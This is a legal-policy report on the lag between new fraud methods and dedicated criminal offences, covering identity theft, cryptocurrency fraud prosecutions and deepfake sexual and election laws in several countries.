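Congress returned to the subject in July 2004 with the Identity Theft Penalty Enhancement Act. Fighting identity theft had become a popular cause by then, and a Congressional Research Service survey (2004) listed 27 further proposals.

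The 2004 act created the crime of aggravated identity theft. A person commits it by knowingly transferring, possessing or using someone else's means of identification, without lawful authority, "during and in relation to" any of several listed felonies, including mail, wire and bank fraud. The sentence is a fixed two years on top of the sentence for the other felony, or five years if that felony is a terrorism offence. The judge cannot replace it with probation or shorten the other sentence to make up for it.

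This crime is formally a separate offence, which the prosecutor must charge and prove, but it works as a penalty enhancement. Nobody can commit it without committing another felony, so it cannot close a gap in the law. For measuring lags, this effect matters more than the legal form. The classification makes no difference here, because Congress had created a dedicated offence six years earlier, but it would matter a great deal if a legislature's first law on a new method took this form.

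The Supreme Court has narrowed the offence of aggravated identity theft twice. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) it held that the defendant must know that the identification belongs to a real person. The larger change came in *Dubin v. United States* (2023). David Dubin helped manage a psychology practice in Texas that overcharged Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by overstating the qualifications of the employee who had tested a patient. The patient was real and had been tested, but the bill contained the patient's Medicaid number, and prosecutors argued that this made the fraud aggravated identity theft. Dubin was sentenced to one year for the fraud and two more for aggravated identity theft.

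All nine justices agreed that the aggravated identity theft conviction could not stand. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the Court that the misuse of the identification must be at the "crux" of what makes the conduct criminal. In a fraud case, the offender must use the identification to deceive someone about who is involved, and a lie about how or when a service was provided is not enough. Under the government's reading, she noted, a lawyer who rounded up her hours on a client's bill could face the extra two years. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that judges could apply the "crux" test consistently, and thought the statute too vague to be constitutional.

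The problem was that almost every fraud on an insurer or a customer involves somebody's name or account number. The Sentencing Commission had seen a similar problem in 1999, when it considered a general penalty increase for any offence involving identification. It warned that the increase would apply to virtually every crime in which someone misused identification, and would treat simple card theft like the takeover of a whole identity. The Supreme Court did not require a closer link between the identification and the fraud until *Dubin*, nineteen years after Congress passed the law.

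An extra penalty for using a particular method also covers more cases as the method becomes more common, without any further vote. A statute that added two years whenever a fraudster used AI would apply both to someone who cloned a daughter's voice and to someone who had a chatbot correct his spelling. Legislators could avoid much of this by requiring that the tool itself carry out the deception, which is roughly the limit Sotomayor had to infer from the words "in relation to".

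### Different crimes under one name

The Budapest Convention has no offence of identity theft, so countries that wanted one had no common text to copy. Their laws have similar names but differ in substance.

| Jurisdiction | Law passed | What it punishes | Years from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 1996 | Taking an identity for an unlawful purpose or to cause loss | 4 |
| United States (federal) | 1998 | Transferring or using identification to commit another crime | 6 |
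| South Australia | 2003 | Using another person's details to commit a serious crime | 11 |
| Canada | 2009 | Obtaining or possessing details for use in a crime of deceit | 17 |
| Australia (federal) | 2011 | Dealing in or possessing details for use in a serious federal crime | 19 |
| France | 2011 | Impersonating someone to disturb their peace or harm their honour | 19 |
| Netherlands | 2014 | Using another person's details to hide or misuse an identity, where harm may result | 22 |
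| United Kingdom | None by the end of 2024 | | At least 32 |

Canada's Parliament passed its identity theft law in October 2009, though the law is often dated to 2010 because it took effect that January. Canada had long punished "personation" (impersonating someone to gain an advantage). The 2009 act renamed that crime identity fraud and added a new offence of gathering another person's identity information beforehand. Canada's 17-year lag is therefore the time the law took to cover this preparatory stage.

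South Australia took a similar approach to preparation. An offender who misuses someone's details in order to commit a serious crime faces the penalty for attempting that crime. The law exempts minors who pretend to be older to buy alcohol or tobacco. It also allows a court to give the impersonated person a certificate describing what happened. Australia's federal law later did the same. Such a certificate might have helped Hartle deal with the mortgage company.

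France is the least comparable case. Its ordinary fraud offence already covered people who used a false name to obtain money. The 2011 law punishes impersonation that torments or discredits someone, for example through a fake online profile, with up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. A count of laws against identity theft for profit should arguably exclude this law.

The lags outside the United States may also be too long, because their starting date comes from an American credit bureau's 1992 figure and remote credit did not spread everywhere at the same time. For these countries, the last column shows the time since the problem was visible in the United States, rather than since they noticed it at home.

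The United Kingdom chose a technology-neutral offence. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain money or property or to cause someone a loss. The lie need not be believed, so someone who applies for a loan in a neighbour's name commits fraud even if the lender refuses. The Act also punishes possession of any "article" for use in fraud, which includes electronic data such as a file of other people's names and birth dates. The American identity theft offence did not cover possession of such a file until 2004. The Act's offences apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Scotland relies on its common law of fraud.

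The Fraud Act creates no crime specifically against the person impersonated, and it does not cover an impostor who wants only to humiliate someone, though other offences may. In 2022 a House of Lords committee recommended that the government consult on a separate offence of identity theft, or else that sentencing guidelines treat identity theft as a serious aggravating factor in fraud. These proposals are a reason to treat the United Kingdom as a censored case, since Parliament may still act.

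Leaving out the United Kingdom would make the average lag too low. The five completed national lags (the United States, Canada, Australia, France and the Netherlands) average 16.6 years. Including the United Kingdom, at its minimum of 32 years, raises the average to at least 19. Even that is probably too low for countries in general, since the other five are in the comparison because they passed a law.

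## Cryptocurrency fraud

A cryptocurrency is digital money that a network of computers records on a shared ledger, called a blockchain, with no bank in charge. Bitcoin, the first, launched in January 2009, and swindlers were using it in large frauds by 2011. Nearly eighteen years after the launch, neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament had created a fraud offence that names cryptocurrency. American prosecutors have convicted most of the big offenders under older laws, though they have lost several cases involving unusual kinds of trading. The clearest exception is Brazil, which added a crypto fraud offence to its penal code in December 2022.

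### A Ponzi scheme in bitcoin

The first large case was legally simple. From September 2011 to September 2012, Trendon Shavers, a Texan who called himself "pirateat40", offered investors up to seven percent interest a week on bitcoin they lent him. He said he would earn the interest by trading and lending the coins, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced For Operating Bitcoin Ponzi Scheme*, he took in about 146,000 bitcoin, then worth roughly $807,000. At one point he held about seven percent of the bitcoin in public circulation. At least 48 of his roughly 100 investors lost money.

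The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American investment regulator, sued Shavers in July 2013. He argued that he had not sold securities, because the Supreme Court's test for an "investment contract" requires an investment of money and bitcoin was not money. The judge rejected this in August 2013 because people could buy goods with bitcoin and exchange it for ordinary currencies. Lund, the Virginia student, had won with a similar argument about computer time, helped by the strict reading that courts give to criminal statutes. Shavers could not rely on that strict reading, because the SEC's case was civil and the word "money" came from a test that judges had written themselves.

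The civil case ended in 2014 with an order to pay more than $40 million. Shavers pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud in September 2015, and in July 2016 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. This was the first federal securities fraud case involving a bitcoin scheme. The US attorney, Preet Bharara, called the crime "a modern spin" on an age-old fraud.

### The collapse of FTX

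Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud was thousands of times larger, but prosecutors did not need a new law for it either. He founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought and stored cryptocurrency, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. The U.S. Department of Justice describes how he misappropriated billions of dollars that customers had deposited with FTX, and defrauded its investors of more than $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders of more than $1.3 billion. In November 2023 a jury convicted him on seven counts:

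- two of wire fraud
- two of conspiracy to commit wire fraud
- one each of conspiracy to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering

None of these crimes is specific to cryptocurrency. An online exchange constantly sends messages across state and national borders, so the wire fraud statute easily covered FTX.

In 2024, a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. On appeal, he argued that the judge had wrongly stopped him from showing that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually have got their money back. Some of FTX's investments turned out well, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic, which helped to pay restitution. The appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that the court held he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to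 Alameda, regardless of whether he believed he could return it.

In *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, the newsletter writer Molly White attributes the rejection partly to *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision holding that someone who lies to get another person's money or property commits fraud even without intending to leave the victim poorer. General fraud law was therefore becoming clearer while the crypto case was in progress, which helped the prosecution. In September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction. His petition concerns evidence of victims' losses and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, and either issue could also arise in a fraud involving houses or shares.

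Alexander Mashinsky, who founded the crypto lender Celsius, received 12 years in prison for commodities and securities fraud after telling customers that their assets were safer with him than in a bank. Like Shavers and Bankman-Fried, he had lied to people about what he would do with their property, and the fact that the property was cryptocurrency did not make the lie harder to prove.

### Borrowing from a program

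The harder cases involve people who made money from software without obviously lying to anyone. Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran automatically on a blockchain. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg extracted about $110 million from it in three steps:

1. He traded with himself, using two accounts, in contracts whose value followed the price of MNGO, Mango's own token.
2. He bought MNGO on other platforms and so drove up the price that Mango used to value his contracts.
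3. He used the inflated contracts as collateral to borrow other users' cryptocurrency, which prosecutors say he never intended to repay.

A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, which has no bearing on whether Eisenberg's conduct was a crime. He acquitted Eisenberg only of wire fraud, for lack of evidence.

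DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains why the judge found no false statement. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that a user who pressed the "borrow" button promised to repay. Eisenberg also had not misrepresented his collateral, because the platform itself measured the collateral's market value.

Prosecutors appealed and filed their brief on 22 December 2025, but there was no sign of a ruling by late 2026. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily means to take something with the intention of returning it, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also deny that the software makes the case special, since banks approve loans by computer too. A Missouri court had accepted a similar argument in the cash-machine case, but the defendant there had implicitly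 passed himself off as the cardholder, whereas Eisenberg used his own accounts. The price was also real in the sense that MNGO briefly traded at it.

Some defenders of such trades say that "code is law", meaning that anything a blockchain program allows is permissible. Subramanian's ruling supports them less than the acquittal suggests. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that he assessed the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by its effect on the broader market, not by what Mango's code permitted. American commodities law may therefore already cover the most harmful thing Eisenberg did.

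### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

The Peraire-Bueno case is better evidence of a gap. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, programmers educated at MIT, made about $25 million in 12 seconds on Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency network. Computers called validators check Ethereum's transactions and add them to the ledger in batches. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which had a bug.

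The victims were the owners of automated trading programs, or bots, which look for pending purchases, buy the same token first and resell it at a higher price. According to prosecutors, the brothers posted purchases as bait. The bots bought little-traded tokens to resell to the brothers a moment later. The brothers then used the bug to rearrange the batch so that they sold such tokens to the bots instead of buying them, leaving the bots with nearly worthless tokens.

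Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and other crimes, in the first federal prosecution of a scheme of this type. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that jurors heard three weeks of highly technical evidence and deliberated for three days without agreeing. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025.

Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, reports that she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that mattered to the people who lost money. She added that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did. She left open whether their conduct was moral or broke a law they had not been charged under.

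The brothers' acquittal is much more secure than Eisenberg's. If a judge overrules a guilty verdict, an appeals court can restore it without a second trial. But the brothers' jury never reached a verdict, and the Supreme Court held in 1977 that the government cannot appeal a judge's acquittal after a deadlock.

### What a new fraud offence would have changed

These three men would probably not have been convicted even under a fraud offence that named cryptocurrency, because nearly every definition of fraud requires deception. If Clarke was right that the brothers deceived nobody, they would also have been innocent of a "cryptocurrency fraud" offence that required deception. A legislature could instead write trading rules for these markets, and prosecutors might be able to treat exploiting a software bug as computer intrusion, though the owners of a public network have arguably authorised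 anyone to use it.

Nathaniel Chastain's case depended on another element. He was a product manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique digital tokens often linked to pictures. He knew which NFTs OpenSea was about to feature on its homepage, bought them beforehand and resold them at a profit. Prosecutors called this insider trading but charged it as wire fraud, arguing that he had stolen confidential information from his employer.

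An appeals court vacated Chastain's conviction on 31 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that, under the jury instructions, jurors could convict him even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea and so was not "property" under the wire fraud statute. Steptoe's *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction in Crypto Insider Trading Case* adds that the instructions also let jurors rely on vague social conventions about honesty. The court did not decide that trading on such information could never be fraud, and a jury given better instructions might still have convicted him.

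Fraud prosecutions also fail for this kind of reason in old markets. WilmerHale discusses Eisenberg's case alongside that of Mark Johnson, a bank's former head of foreign exchange trading. Johnson was convicted of wire fraud in 2017, and the same appeals court overturned his conviction in 2025. These cases show that wire fraud law has limits, but only the Peraire-Buenos' case depended heavily on how a blockchain works.

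### Three kinds of crypto law

Many countries have passed laws on cryptocurrency, but not all of these laws were responses to fraud, so it helps to separate three kinds when counting them.

**Licensing and disclosure rules** govern who may run a crypto business and what they must tell customers, and violations are often crimes. The American GENIUS Act of July 2025, for example, regulates stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Anyone who knowingly issues one in the United States without permission faces up to five years in prison. This should not count as a fraud offence, because it depends on whether the issuer has permission, not on whether it deceives anyone. The Act also makes it a crime for executives to certify a false report about the assets behind a stablecoin, which is closer to fraud but applies only to that report.

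The CLARITY Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, was mainly meant to divide supervision of crypto markets between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The House version did not create a general crime of crypto fraud.

**Market-abuse offences** punish insider dealing, price manipulation and deceptive trading in crypto-assets. Japan added them to its financial markets law in 2019. South Korea's Virtual Asset User Protection Act, which passed in June 2023 and took effect in July 2024, sets rules for safeguarding customers' assets and makes unfair trading a crime. Offenders face at least one year in prison, and up to life if they gained enough. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation of 2023 also bans insider dealing and manipulation, but it creates no crimes. Member states must provide administrative penalties and may use criminal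 ones instead.

Only fraud offences that name crypto correspond to the dedicated offences for mail or wire fraud. Bills in New York, first introduced in 2022, proposed several, including "virtual token fraud" and "illegal rug pulls". In a rug pull, developers promote a new token, sell their own holdings and abandon it. Under the 2022 text, a developer would have committed the rug pull offence by selling more than ten percent of the tokens within five years of the last sale.

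That definition does not mention deceit. It would have spared prosecutors the difficulty that defeated them against the Peraire-Buenos, but it would also have criminalised developers who sold early for innocent reasons. A dedicated offence can therefore go beyond general fraud law if legislators replace the deceit requirement with something easier to prove, as they did when they made unauthorised access to a computer a crime in itself.

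### Brazil's crypto fraud offence

Brazil chose a more conventional definition. Its December 2022 law mostly regulates crypto businesses, but the law's full title also refers to a crime of fraud using virtual assets, securities or financial assets (Presidência da República, *Lei nº 14.478, de 21 de dezembro de 2022*, 2022). The offence, article 171-A of the penal code, took effect in June 2023. It carries four to eight years in prison and a fine, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

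The offender must organise, manage, offer or distribute portfolios, or act as an intermediary in transactions, involving any of those assets. He must do so to gain an illicit advantage at someone else's expense, by misleading a person through a trick or other fraudulent means. Most of the wording about advantage and deception is copied from article 171, Brazil's ordinary fraud offence. The main differences are that article 171-A requires the offender only to aim for the advantage, not to obtain it, and carries a much heavier sentence than the one to five years for ordinary fraud.

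But the new offence filled a fairly small gap. In 2021 Brazil had already introduced a sentence of four to eight years for fraud by social media, telephone or email, which would cover many crypto scams. Brazilian courts had also applied the country's law on financial crimes to virtual assets before 2022. According to a bulletin by the law firm TozziniFreire, the changes to that law largely confirmed existing practice.

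Article 171-A meets the definition of a dedicated offence because it names virtual assets, just as the American wire fraud statute names radio and television along with older technologies. Some people may object to calling it a crypto offence because it also covers securities and "any financial assets", so a broker who lies about ordinary shares could violate it.

The same law raised the penalty for money laundering by between one-third and two-thirds when the offender uses a virtual asset, according to a document from Brazil's Senado Federal. This is a penalty enhancement and should be counted separately. Most of the law's backers had been thinking about regulation. The bill began in 2015 as a proposal to bring virtual currencies under the central bank's supervision and took seven years to pass.

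### Strict and loose counts

Under a strict definition, a jurisdiction adopts a crypto fraud offence when it passes a general fraud offence that names crypto-assets. A loose definition also includes market abuse offences that name them. Neither includes licensing offences. The table gives each lag to the nearest year, measured from both Bitcoin's launch and the start of Shavers's scheme in September 2011.

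| Jurisdiction | Law passed | Definition met | Years from 2009 launch | Years from Shavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | May 2019 | Loose | 10 | 8 |
| Brazil | December 2022 | Strict and loose | 14 | 11 |
| European Union | May 2023 | Loose, where a member state uses criminal penalties | 14 | 12 |
| South Korea | June 2023 | Loose | 14 | 12 |
| United States (federal) | No strict offence by December 2026 | | At least 18 | At least 15 |
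| United Kingdom | No strict offence by December 2026 | | At least 18 | At least 15 |

The first-adopter lag is thus 14 years under the strict definition and 10 under the loose one. The line between the two definitions is not entirely clear, because the Japanese and South Korean laws both include a clause against obtaining money through false or misleading statements in a crypto transaction, which looks a lot like fraud. This report counts them as market abuse laws because legislators took the clause from securities regulation and confined it to trading. A reader who finds that distinction too fine can treat Japan as the first adopter under the strict definition too, which makes the lag 10 years.

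The choice of starting date matters less than it did for the telegraph, but Shavers is the better one for comparing how fast legislatures respond to a problem, because hardly anyone owned bitcoin in 2009 and there was little to steal. The United States and the United Kingdom are censored cases, meaning that neither has yet passed a law naming this kind of fraud, and perhaps neither ever will.

### Why the pressure stayed low

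The simplest explanation for the missing offence is that general fraud law worked. The SEC sued Shavers less than two years after his scheme began, and Bankman-Fried was in prison within about a year of FTX's collapse. The response to the collapse of TerraUSD and Luna, two linked tokens created by the South Korean entrepreneur Do Kwon, also supports this explanation. The tokens lost about $40 billion in value in a few days in May 2022. South Korea passed its Act the following year, while American prosecutors charged Kwon with existing crimes. A judge in New York sentenced him to 15 years in December 2025.

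Yet American states rushed to pass computer crime laws even though older laws had worked in most cases. Cryptocurrency fraud may differ because a new law would add less. The computer laws punished access itself, and the identity theft laws recognised a new kind of victim. Someone who loses bitcoin to a Ponzi scheme is already legally a victim of fraud, so a special offence would give that person almost nothing.

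Politics could also explain part of the delay. The early computer crime laws met no organised opposition, but the crypto industry is rich and well organised. White writes that President Trump accepted hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign support from the industry. Even so, the industry had more to gain from influencing the licensing rules than from blocking a specific crypto fraud offence, and American campaign money does not explain why Britain has no such offence.

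The failed prosecutions could still change this, because similar failures led legislators in Canada and Britain to act against hackers. Canada took five years to legislate after its supreme court's ruling, and Britain took about two. At the same pace, Congress would respond to the acquittals of 2025 and 2026 between 2027 and 2031. Given what Clarke found missing, it would have more reason to write rules for trading than to pass another law against lying.

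## Deepfake sexual images and election deepfakes

A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or recording that realistically shows a person doing or saying something they did not. The name comes from a Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with famous actresses' faces swapped onto other women's bodies. About a year and a half later, Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video to influence an election. Identity theft, the next fastest case, took at least four years. Several countries have since made it a crime to make or spread deepfake sexual images, so AI-specific offences already exist outside the law of fraud.

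### Virginia and Texas in 2019

Virginia acted first, by widening an existing law. Since 2014 it had been a crime there to spread nude images of another person maliciously, with the aim of coercing, harassing or intimidating. According to LegiScan's *VA HB2678* (2019), an amendment approved on 18 March 2019 extended "another person" to anyone whose image the offender had used to create or modify a picture, if that person was recognisable. The amendment took effect on 1 July. The Next Web (2019) gives the maximum penalty as 12 months in prison and a $2,500 fine.

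The amendment does not mention AI, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *2019 legislative update* (2019) described it as covering "photo-shopped" pictures. People had been pasting faces onto other people's bodies for years, but the law firm Williams Mullen's *Virginia Takes First Step to Address “Deep Fake” Images and Video* (2019) noted that the older fakes were often easy to spot.

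Texas created a new crime through a bill that became law on 14 June 2019 and took effect on 1 September. The offence is creating a "deep fake video" and causing its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It is a Class A misdemeanour, which in Texas carries up to a year in jail.

The Texas Senate's version of the bill defined a deepfake as a video "created with artificial intelligence", but the final text leaves those words out. It covers any video, made with intent to deceive, that appears to show a real person performing an action that never occurred. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove which software the defendant used, and a skilled editor or a good lookalike could break the law without any AI. The definition covers only video, so it would not have covered the January 2024 robocall in which a cloned voice of President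 Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote.

### Laws that do not mention AI

Few of these laws contain the words "artificial intelligence", so the count depends on how we treat those that don't. We count an offence as AI-specific if the law describes synthetic media made to pass as real, such as fabricated or altered images that look genuine, even if it also covers images made by older methods.

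To count, a law must also create a new crime. Virginia's amendment only widened an existing one, so Texas is the first adopter. Counting Virginia instead would shorten the lag by only three months.

A stricter rule that counted only statutes mentioning AI by name would exclude Texas and every British offence described below. It would mostly measure drafting style, because legislators who were clearly responding to deepfakes often chose wording that did not tie the crime to one technique.

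### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, created two parallel federal crimes of publishing intimate images online, one for genuine images and one for "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means", that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a genuine one. The definition mentions AI but would also cover a convincing fake made in an ordinary photo editor.

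Where the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and that:

- the person shown did not consent to its publication
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm

The offence for genuine images has the same structure except for the first item, which requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the victim could reasonably expect privacy when the image was made or obtained. That test would make little sense for a forgery, because the scene never happened, so the drafters used lack of consent for forgeries instead.

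If the victim is under 18, the prosecution must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, with a maximum of 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor. Making a forgery and keeping it private is not a crime under the Act.

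The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the Act defines neither "knowingly" nor "publish". Courts may have to decide whether someone who sends a forgery to a single friend has published it.

The Act also gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this duty, and ignoring it is not a crime under the Act.

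Prosecutors began using the new crimes quickly. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler was sentenced in September 2026 to 15 years in prison for offences involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. No single offence under the Act carries more than three years, so most of his sentence must come from other crimes or from several counts added together.

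### Sharing, creating and supplying in Britain

The British Parliament has criminalised sexual deepfakes in stages. Most of the provisions apply only in England and Wales.

| What the law covers | Act | In force | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a real or fake intimate image | Online Safety Act 2023 | January 2024 | 6 months, or 2 years with certain motives |
| Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | 6 February 2026 | 6 months |
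| Making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 3 years |
| Making, possessing or supplying a tool for child abuse images | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Not by August 2026 | 5 years |

The sharing offence replaced a 2015 law that expressly excluded images that were sexual only because someone had altered them. The new offence covers a photograph or film that "appears to show" someone in an intimate state, including one made by computer graphics. It meets the test for an AI-specific offence, though it punishes sharing genuine photographs in the same way.

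The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* went further than American federal law by making it a crime to create a "purported intimate image" without consent, even if the creator never shows it to anyone. Asking for such an image is also a crime, even if no one produces it, and wherever the person asked is. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they had a reasonable excuse.

This Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, but the government took more than seven months to bring the two offences into force. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), attributes the eventual decision to a scandal over users asking Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, to sexualise people's photographs. On 15 January 2026 the minister Alex Davies-Jones told a parliamentary committee, in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026), that she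 had signed the commencement regulations that day. Parliament had passed the law the previous summer, so the scandal cannot explain why it did so.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) then made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a "thing", including a program or an online service, for use in creating purported intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant was supplying it for that use. The offence is aimed at "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. A company that sells a general image generator could defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make such images without the consent of the person shown.

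A parallel offence covers tools for making sexual images of children. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes this as a ban on "AI-models", but the section again refers only to a "thing". This offence was not yet in force in August 2026, when the nudification offence had been in force for over a month.

Police have found the new laws hard to enforce. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several investigations into images made with Grok stalled because officers could not identify suspects, get data from X or pursue people abroad.

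### The chatbot offence that Parliament dropped

Parliament came close to creating an offence that named AI directly. On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords amended the Crime and Policing Bill, against the government's wishes, to create offences of making or providing a chatbot that can produce illegal content. Figueiredo (2026), in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers’ backing*, reports that companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks, and that breaches would have carried up to five years in prison.

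The government preferred to regulate. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), ministers argued in April that a power to make regulations would remove doubt about whether services like Grok fell under the Online Safety Act, and would leave time to consult experts. They also offered a progress report by the end of the year. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the offences, replied that chatbots were already grooming and coercing children and that she had received "process, not action". UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that on 16 April she asked the Lords to insist on her amendments and lost by 121 votes to 115.

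The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April with the power but not the offences. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) states that the Act creates a chatbot offence, but the vote and the official factsheet show that it does not.

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit certain crimes. The regulations could give AI services the same duties that large platforms already have to deal with fraudulent advertisements. The government must report on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it publishes draft regulations first. Section 248 names AI repeatedly, but it does not count as an AI-specific offence because it creates no crime.

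### South Korea, Canada and Denmark

In March 2020 South Korea became the first of the countries compared here to pass a national law, making it a crime to produce or distribute fake sexual videos of a person against their will. Producing them was initially a crime only if the maker meant to distribute them. In September 2024, after a wave of deepfakes of schoolgirls and young women, the National Assembly removed that condition and also made it a crime to possess or watch such material. A separate law, passed in December 2023, bans election deepfakes during the 90 days before a vote.

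Canada's ban on election deepfakes became law in June 2026. BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* (2026) explains that election law already punished people who falsely presented themselves, or someone else, as a candidate. That arguably did not cover publishing a fake video of a party leader. The new offence covers anyone who, intending to mislead, creates or distributes an imitation of a political figure's voice or image that people are likely to mistake for the real person. Parody and satire are a defence.

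Denmark introduced a bill in October 2026 to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes. The bill probably creates a civil right rather than a crime. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) traces it to a political agreement of June 2025, when the plan was to amend copyright law so that people could demand the removal of deepfakes and claim compensation. The bill does not belong in a count of offences unless its final text adds a criminal penalty.

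| Jurisdiction | Law passed | Type | Years from late 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | June 2019 | Election | 1.5 |
| South Korea | March 2020 | Sexual | 2.5 |
| United Kingdom | October 2023 | Sexual | 6 |
| South Korea | December 2023 | Election | 6 |
| United States (federal) | May 2025 | Sexual | 7.5 |
| Canada | June 2026 | Election | 8.5 |

Texas and South Korea acted quickly, but Congress took seven and a half years, longer than the six it took to act on identity theft.

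It is harder to tell how fast deepfake offences spread among the American states. Orrick's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025) counts almost forty states with "some form of legislation targeting online abuse" by May 2025. That description could include laws that cover only genuine images, so the count does not show when half the states had a deepfake offence.

### Why the first laws came so soon

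The old laws on intimate images did not clearly cover fakes. They were written to stop people from exposing something private, usually a photograph that the victim had taken or agreed to. A fake image exposes nothing private, so a court that read the law strictly could find that no crime had occurred. The British law of 2015 explicitly excluded fakes. By contrast, existing laws mostly covered crypto fraud.

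Legislators could also fill the gap easily because they had a recent model. Virginia's law on genuine images was five years old when the state extended it to cover fakes by adding a short definition. Congress took its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law and made the forgery offence a near copy of the one for genuine images, much as it had modelled wire fraud on mail fraud.

Sympathetic victims probably helped too. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces the federal Act to October 2023, when classmates used nudification tools on photographs from two high school students' social media profiles. The students' families called for federal action at a hearing in June 2024, and the Act became law eleven months later. By contrast, Bob Hartle, the identity theft victim, first had to persuade officials that he was a victim.

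LegisLetter's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* records that the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. Miers, a law professor, agrees that the harm is serious but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". She mainly objects to the removal system, which she thinks will lead platforms to take down lawful speech.

These explanations fit the election laws less well. Texas had no well-known victim in 2019, and the earliest election deepfake that BetaKit mentions appeared in Slovakia four years later. Texas legislators were acting on a prediction. Being candidates themselves may have helped, because they could easily imagine being the target.

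### Election deepfakes in court

American courts have been hostile to laws against deceptive election material, because the First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, including many false statements. TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024) notes that in 2023 a Texas appeals court held part of the election code section that contains the deepfake offence unconstitutional in *Ex parte Stafford*. That part punished people who misrepresented the source of a campaign message. The ruling did not apply to the deepfake offence, but both provisions punish deceptive political messages meant to influence an election, so a defendant charged over a deepfake could raise a similar objection.

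The best-known ruling on deepfakes is *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice, challenged a 2024 California law that allowed lawsuits over materially deceptive election content. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked almost all of the law, finding that it would suppress satire and criticism and that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. He struck it down the following year. The law carried no prison sentences, and an equally broad criminal ban would be at least as hard to defend.

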